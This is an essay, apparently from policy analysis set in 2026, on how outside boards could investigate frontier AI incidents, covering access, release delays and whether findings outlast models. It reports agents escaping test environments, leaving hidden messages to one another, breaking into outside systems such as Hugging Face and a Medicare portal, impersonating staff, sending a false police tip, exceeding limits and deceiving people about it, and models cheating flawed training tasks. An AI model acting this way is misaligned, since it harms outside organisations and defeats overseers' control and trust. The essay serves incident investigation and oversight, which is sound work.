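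Raising money for investigations may be easier than finding people who understand how companies train frontier models and can leave other work at a day's notice. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly to investigate incidents. LawAI published a report in 2025 on bringing technical experts into government during AI-related national security crises. A reserve of such experts could expand a small permanent staff, though the Cyber Safety Review Board's experience suggests that part-time members with demanding jobs soon become overstretched.

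Experts who help investigate AI incidents will often have ties to the developers. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. Less than two weeks later, agents running on that model and on OpenAI's research model began leaving their test environment, and METR researchers helped investigate. There is no sign that the earlier evaluation affected their findings, but if it had missed a warning sign, they would have had to report their own organization's mistake. Investigating another developer's incident could raise the same problem, because METR has also run pilot projects with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An investigation board could avoid this conflict by taking evidence from evaluators but having someone else lead the inquiry. The same rule should apply to government evaluators who had approved a model.

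Investigating some incidents will require security clearances, which can take months to obtain, so investigators would need them before an incident happened. A clearance from one country may not be enough. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare, the national health scheme. A US team would need Australia's cooperation to examine that portal, and might have to leave details out of its public report.

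Investigators must also protect what they collect. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public AI models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but a team holding unreleased model weights would be a much more attractive target. Working at the developer's offices reduces that risk but also gives the developer more control. Fortune asks why OpenAI allowed the outside investigators only six days on site. A secure room there, open to the team for as long as they need it, would be a reasonable compromise.

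Agreeing on terms in advance would save the most time. OpenAI and the outside investigators took eight days after the company's disclosure to agree on terms, and the investigators started work on a nearly complete set of transcripts 17 days after that. A standing agreement could settle the scope, the format of the records, access to models without safety filters, and who decides what to redact. It could also allow investigators to run a model that the company has shut down.

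Developers have already given outsiders this kind of access without an emergency. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report*. But a company can withdraw voluntary access when an incident becomes embarrassing, so the team would still need subpoena power. If a company fought the subpoena in court, the 30-day report would probably be late or incomplete.

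Fear of lawsuits could also slow investigations. Hoefer observes that engineers can learn from a candid report what failed, but plaintiffs can also learn from it what the company knew and when. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbour arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for early and frank reports. Aviation has a precedent, since US law bars NTSB accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. The protection should cover reporting but not the conduct that caused the accident, or a company could escape liability by reporting promptly.

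### Making the next model wait

A rule could instead delay new model releases to give investigators time to finish. The federal practices of October already contain a limited version of this. They advise developers to strengthen their controls before an affected system resumes operation, according to Hoefer. The advice is voluntary and does not stop a developer from releasing a different model in the meantime.

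OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after testing it internally. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

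GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, between 17 and 47 days after the shelved model was due. That was 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, which matches OpenAI's median interval between releases. In this case, OpenAI rejected a finished model and still kept to its usual pace. Nobody outside the company had to complete an investigation first.

A rule that tied releases to outside findings would depend heavily on which report the developer had to wait for:

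| Rule, if it had applied to OpenAI after July 2026 | Earliest release of GPT-6 Astra | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the outside report | 26 August 2026 | None |
| Wait for the report, then 30 days to act on it | 25 September 2026 | 22 days |
| Wait for a final report one year after the intrusion ended | 13 July 2027 | 313 days |

The middle option is the most useful. It would have given OpenAI time to change its safeguards and test the new model for the behaviour investigators had found. Waiting for a final report would usually be excessive, because a developer that had one serious incident a year, each taking a year to investigate, might never be able to release anything.

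A delay before release also doesn't prevent harm during internal use. The main model in the Hugging Face incident caused damage while OpenAI was testing it internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes limiting internal use by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. The law he outlines would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

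If something went wrong early in a wait of 60 to 90 days, and someone noticed it promptly, there would be enough time for the preliminary report in the timetable and many of the experiments. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of an OpenAI agent on a message board in late May and the company's discovery on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A wait would achieve little if staff had seen a warning but evaluators didn't learn of it before the wait ended. It would work better if an incident during the wait automatically extended it until the preliminary report came out.

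Anthropic has begun a shorter version as an experiment, in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That wait would cover the first two entries in the timetable. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, so that it could improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

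### Objections to waiting

Delaying a release also delays its improvements, some of which make models safer. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so if a pending investigation into GPT-4o had blocked GPT-5, people would have kept using the more sycophantic model. A rule could exempt repairs, but developers and regulators would have to agree on what counts as one, and developers can mistake a harmful change for an improvement, as OpenAI did with its faulty GPT-4o update.

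Competitors may also refuse to wait. After news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 before OpenAI's next flagship was ready. A federal rule could bind all three companies, but not their rivals in China. LawAI notes that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development in September, and suggests trade measures as the basis for a deal with China on the pace of AI. A short delay for one developer after a serious incident needs no such deal, because it lasts only weeks and ends on a known date, but the objection that competitors won't wait grows stronger as the delay gets longer.

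If a release delay begins when a company reports an incident, the company has a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents that outsiders might not have traced to them. If disclosure had automatically paused their next releases, their staff would have been under pressure to describe the incidents as minor. A rule could reduce this pressure by imposing a shorter delay on companies that report promptly than on companies that hide an incident.

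David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In regulatory capture, companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The charge has some force for the required risk assessments and outside testing, which a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford more easily than a start-up. It is weaker for the 60-to-90-day wait, which would mainly affect companies whose new models are much stronger than their old ones, including Anthropic. Congress could limit the risk of capture by exempting small developers and giving the companies no say in who investigates them.

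The last objection is that one company's delay hardly changes the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay. It estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to slow the whole field through unilateral delays. But an investigation requires only the developer that had the accident to wait, and only until it can apply the first findings to its next model.

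## Which findings outlast the model

The table below compares how many days investigators took to publish in the main cases, starting from the accident or, in the Hugging Face case, from the end of the intrusion. A company's promised changes count as recommendations.

| Incident | First public facts | First detailed recommendations | Full report | Versions released before the full report | Main causes |
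|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan National collision, January 2025 | 41 | 41 | 363 | Not applicable | Helicopter route too close to a runway approach; FAA did not review it |
| Air India flight 171, June 2025 | 30 | None in the preliminary report | Still open in November 2025 | Not applicable | Not established |
| Stolen Microsoft key, June 2023 | 57 or fewer | 292 | 292 | Microsoft had repaired the faults | Old key still worked; weak security culture |
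| Waymo and school bus, January 2026 | 50 | None by November 2026 | Still open in November 2026 | Not published | Wrong answer from a remote agent, not yet explained |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 5 | 8 | 8 | None, apart from the rollback | Training on users' approval; no test for flattery |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | 3 | 44 | 44 | None, but a new flagship followed 8 days later | Impossible tasks; weak isolation; early warnings that did not stop the tests |

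OpenAI released no new flagship model between either of its incidents and the report on it. Nobody has yet published a year-long investigation of a frontier model, so there is no example of such an investigation producing its findings too late. A less direct test is whether the causes investigators found in one model recurred in later models and in other developers' models.

### Why the findings might be out of date

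If a board reported a year after an accident, the developer would by then have released about five newer flagship models, each with different training data, rewards and tests. It would already have fixed the obvious fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery. The board's advice would be based on a model that few people still used, and a company that followed it might neglect newer problems.

In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside companies' systems during a test in January. It chose not to study this incident as deeply as three similar ones it had already found, because it had discovered this one only recently and had trained that model on a significantly different mix of tasks. It preferred to find out how its newest models would have behaved. The incident was then about seven months old, an age at which the NTSB would still be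 investigating a major air crash.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the categories in incident databases can also become outdated. Categories designed around the AI methods in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". A board's recommendations could become outdated in the same way if they referred to a particular technique.

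### Why the causes might remain

A new release replaces the model but leaves most of the company unchanged. Many of the same people build the next model with much of the same software, and they report to the same managers. The Reagan National investigation also found organisational causes, which would have remained even if every aircraft flying that night had been replaced. Gizmodo quotes the NTSB's finding that the FAA's data analysis, safety assurance and risk assessment had all failed to identify the danger.

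In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for similar weaknesses at a generic AI developer that uses agents to write its own code. They applied three methods that engineers use to find hazards in complex systems. They found that developers' published safety documents name a person or body with authority to expand the use of an AI system, but none with authority to cut it back. A correct order to stop an agent could also come too late if monitoring lagged behind the agent's actions, and staff who review code changes one at a time could miss a gradual weakening of the safeguards. Replacing the model would not fix any of these weaknesses, but the analysis relies on public documents, so a particular company may have already fixed them without saying so.

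METR concluded from its work with four developers that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looks much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model when it comes out (*Progress Report*, 2026).

The best evidence from inside a company is about training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 its staff were producing environments faster than they could check them. In April the company froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Some let the model earn rewards by cheating, and others did not work. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Any model that trained on the flawed tasks could have learned from them.

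To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then put it and eight ordinary Claude models through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The mistrained model carried out the attack in about 38% of runs, and the others never did. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can cause such behaviour, but it does not show that they caused the real incident at OpenAI, which has its own training environments.

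A developer may still remove a cause that has persisted from one model to the next. OpenAI had a test for flattery within about three months of its faulty update. If a developer removes the cause before the board reports, the finding is of little use to that developer, although others may still have the problem. The disagreement is therefore about how often developers find and remove these causes by themselves.

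### The same failures in other models

The fastest recurrence in 2026 happened inside OpenAI. In early July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service for distributing software. According to OpenAI, they blocked the route that the agents had used on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages for one another, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while agents could use earlier message boards and reach the internet. A finding about why agents kept looking for such routes would have outlasted one about the blocked route, which would have been out of date within two days. METR reports that the agents who went looking had usually received a task that was impossible by mistake.

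OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had each broken into the systems of a real organisation during a hacking exercise. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an error in the test setup had left them connected.

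The January incident with Opus 4.6 involved the same outside testing partner and the same kind of error. Anthropic released four flagship models between that incident and the July review without noticing the problem or changing how it checked its partner's work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The choice of model mattered, but models from two developers misbehaved under the same conditions.

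AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents also broke the rules when they had what they needed. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit this quickly enough as models improved. Each more capable release made the unchanged procedure more dangerous, which is close to the reverse of the argument about outdated findings.

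In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, including the 20 visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model filed one application in May and the other 19 in August. The August applications came after Anthropic had published its July findings. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police tip on 18 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and entering personal data but did not mention submitting forms.

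Anthropic's first repairs, in July, had concentrated on hacking exercises, but none of these actions took place in one. A recommendation to keep every test off the live internet until monitoring could stop an agent might have prevented the August visa applications, while a recommendation to check one partner's test setup would not have. Anthropic adopted a similar rule in October, when it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

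*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes another case, drawing on reports that Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published on 13 November. Trajectory, which tests AI models, had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents tried to break into Epoch's live website and impersonated its staff. Trajectory moved them to a local copy of the site, but they twice got back to the real one. Neely identifies the agents only as frontier AI agents, so the case adds little about which developers share the problem. It does show that the problem persisted three months after AISI warned that near-impossible tasks may push models towards breaking rules.

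| Incident in 2026 | Models | Task | Internet access | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model | Often impossible by mistake | Agents got around the block | Staff looked into an early alert and let the test continue |
| Anthropic's hacking exercises | Opus 4.6 (early version), Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased Claude model | Target sometimes out of reach | Open by mistake | Nobody noticed until July or August |
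| AISI's hacking exercise | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Sometimes looked impossible by mistake | Open on purpose | General security monitoring raised the alarm within four days |
| Visa forms and police tip | Claude models, including Haiku 4.5 | Practice visa form did not load | Live websites within reach | Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip |
| Trajectory Labs' test | Unnamed frontier agents | Impossible on purpose | Agents returned to the live site | Lapsed while a manager was on medical leave |

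The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argued in August that the first three incidents in this table had materially different causes and that treating them as one would lead to the wrong remedies. The agents did get online in different ways. OpenAI's exploited a software flaw, Anthropic's used a connection someone had left open, and AISI's had permission, so repairing the flaw at OpenAI would not have helped AISI. But none of the organisations had monitoring that stopped the agents before they acted against outsiders, and most of the agents faced a task they could not complete as intended. Recommendations about monitoring and task design would have applied to nearly all of these cases.

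METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents from a wider range of work. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 21 from safety reports that Anthropic published with its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 21 Anthropic cases, 13 involve Claude Mythos Preview, seven involve Opus 4.7 and one involves Opus 4.6. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone about it.

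These numbers show similar behaviour in several models. METR's *Progress Report* links it to hard tasks, where agents routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. The numbers can't show which developer has the worst problem, because a company that publishes more incidents will have a higher count.

There is also no agreed way to count repeated failures. Anthropic described seven test runs as four incidents, while AISI described 19 actions in 10 runs as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. Until there is an agreed method, a rise in the number of incidents could simply mean that companies are grouping failures differently.

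### How newer models behaved in the same tests

Anthropic also measured recurrence directly in its fuller assessment of September 2026, by recreating parts of the summer's incidents as simulations and running eight of its models through them. In one simulation, the model had to complete a hacking exercise that it could solve only by breaking the rules. In another, it was given ordinary programming work that it could not finish without testing the limits of its closed environment.

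| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but in the hacking exercise both did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Over the same seven months, a closely related kind of misbehaviour, attempting to leave the closed environment, fell from 56% of runs with Opus 4.6 to none with Mythos 5.1. If a board had reported on the February model in September, its findings on escape attempts would have been out of date, but its findings on hacking would still have been useful. The board could have found this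 out by running the newer models.

The percentages probably overstate how often the models would do this in real use. An AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models caused severe harm only when they said they believed, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's poor results, but it identified a decision that probably contributed. The company had trained two versions of the model, only one of them on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it had failed. There was weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

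OpenAI had made a similar choice in April 2025, when it trusted good user trials over its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The two faults were different, and neither company's later models had them to the same degree. But in both cases staff had uncertain evidence of a safety problem and clear evidence that people liked the model. Developers will face the same choice with every release, so a finding about how they should make it would stay useful for a long time.

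### A worked illustration

Whether a cause persists through successive model releases depends heavily on what kind of cause it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer releases a new model every three months and a cause has probability *p* of surviving each release. After 12 months there have been four releases, so the chance that the cause is still present is *p*⁴.

| Chance of surviving each release | Present after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
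|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 41% | 26% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% | 66% |

A quirk of one model's training might have a *p* of 0.5, so a year-long investigation would almost certainly finish too late. A weakness in how the company tests its models might have a *p* of 0.95, so it would more likely than not still be there even after a two-year investigation.

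Multiplying the probabilities assumes that releases are independent, so the chance that the cause disappears at a given release is the same whatever happened at earlier ones. This is unrealistic for several reasons.

Investigators rarely know at the start whether a cause is fragile or durable. Suppose half of all causes are fragile, with a *p* of 0.5, and half are durable, with a *p* of 0.95. After a year, about 6% of the fragile causes and 81% of the durable ones would still be present, or about 44% of all causes. Using the average *p* of 0.725 would give only about 28% (0.725⁴). Because the fragile causes disappear early, about 93% of those still present after a year would be durable, and a cause that had lasted that long would have a 92% chance of surviving the next release. A board that reports late can therefore make its findings more useful by checking whether the cause is still present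 in the current model.

Successive models also share software and training environments, so the same cause of failure may persist through several models and then disappear from all of them together. Anthropic's overhaul in April could have removed many flaws at once, in which case flaws would not have declined smoothly from one release to the next.

Causes can also return in later models, which the formula does not account for. Anthropic scored its models on biased reasoning, the tendency to explain away evidence that an action is wrong, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, the later Mythos 5 about 4 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. An investigator who had seen only Mythos Preview's score might have ended the investigation too early.

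Finally, an early warning from an investigation should lower *p*, because a developer that knows about a cause will usually try to remove it. If the cause is gone by the time the final report appears, the preliminary report may have prompted the fix.

### Evidence, access and speed

The cases also differ in what investigators were able to learn, whatever the cause was.

| Case | Who held most of the evidence | Could investigators run the old version? | What they left open |
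|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan National | The NTSB, the FAA and the Army | Partly, through instrument tests and simulations | Little |
| Microsoft key | Microsoft | No, because they did not have the key | How the hackers obtained it |
| Waymo | Waymo, with some video from the school district | Only with Waymo's help | Why the remote agent was wrong, so far |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | OpenAI could | Whether earlier versions were safe |
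| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Not the main model | Training, safeguards and staff decisions |
| Anthropic's hacking exercises | Anthropic | Anthropic could | A single root cause |

Anthropic changed its conclusions because it could still run the old models. In July it reported that its unreleased research model had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, and found this somewhat encouraging. It later restarted the model many times from the same point, and the model stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts, so the good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not rerun the main model there in the same way.

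AISI had the records of its own test, but Lowenstein Sandler points out that the developers gave it only summaries of the models' reasoning, which AISI warned might be less faithful than the original. Partly for this reason, AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Anthropic had the complete reasoning for its own incidents and still found it hard to interpret.

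Speed affected both the conclusions and the search in the July review. Anthropic published a week after it started looking, and concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures in the models. In September it withdrew that judgement, which had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and explained that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had constrained the analysis. The hurried search had also missed the January incident, which came to light only when staff were collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

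Even so, the quick review was worth doing. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations within four days of starting it, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. A slower review would have left them exposed for longer. Anthropic could have published the same facts just as quickly and waited to say what caused the models' behaviour.

The terms of OpenAI's investigation narrowed its questions at least as much as the schedule did. On 30 July, according to MeriTalk, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation that would also judge whether existing safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's agreement with its outside investigators, reached the day before, excluded that question. METR's later agreement with Anthropic is much broader. It covers records outside the dates of the incidents and lets employees share confidential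 information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.
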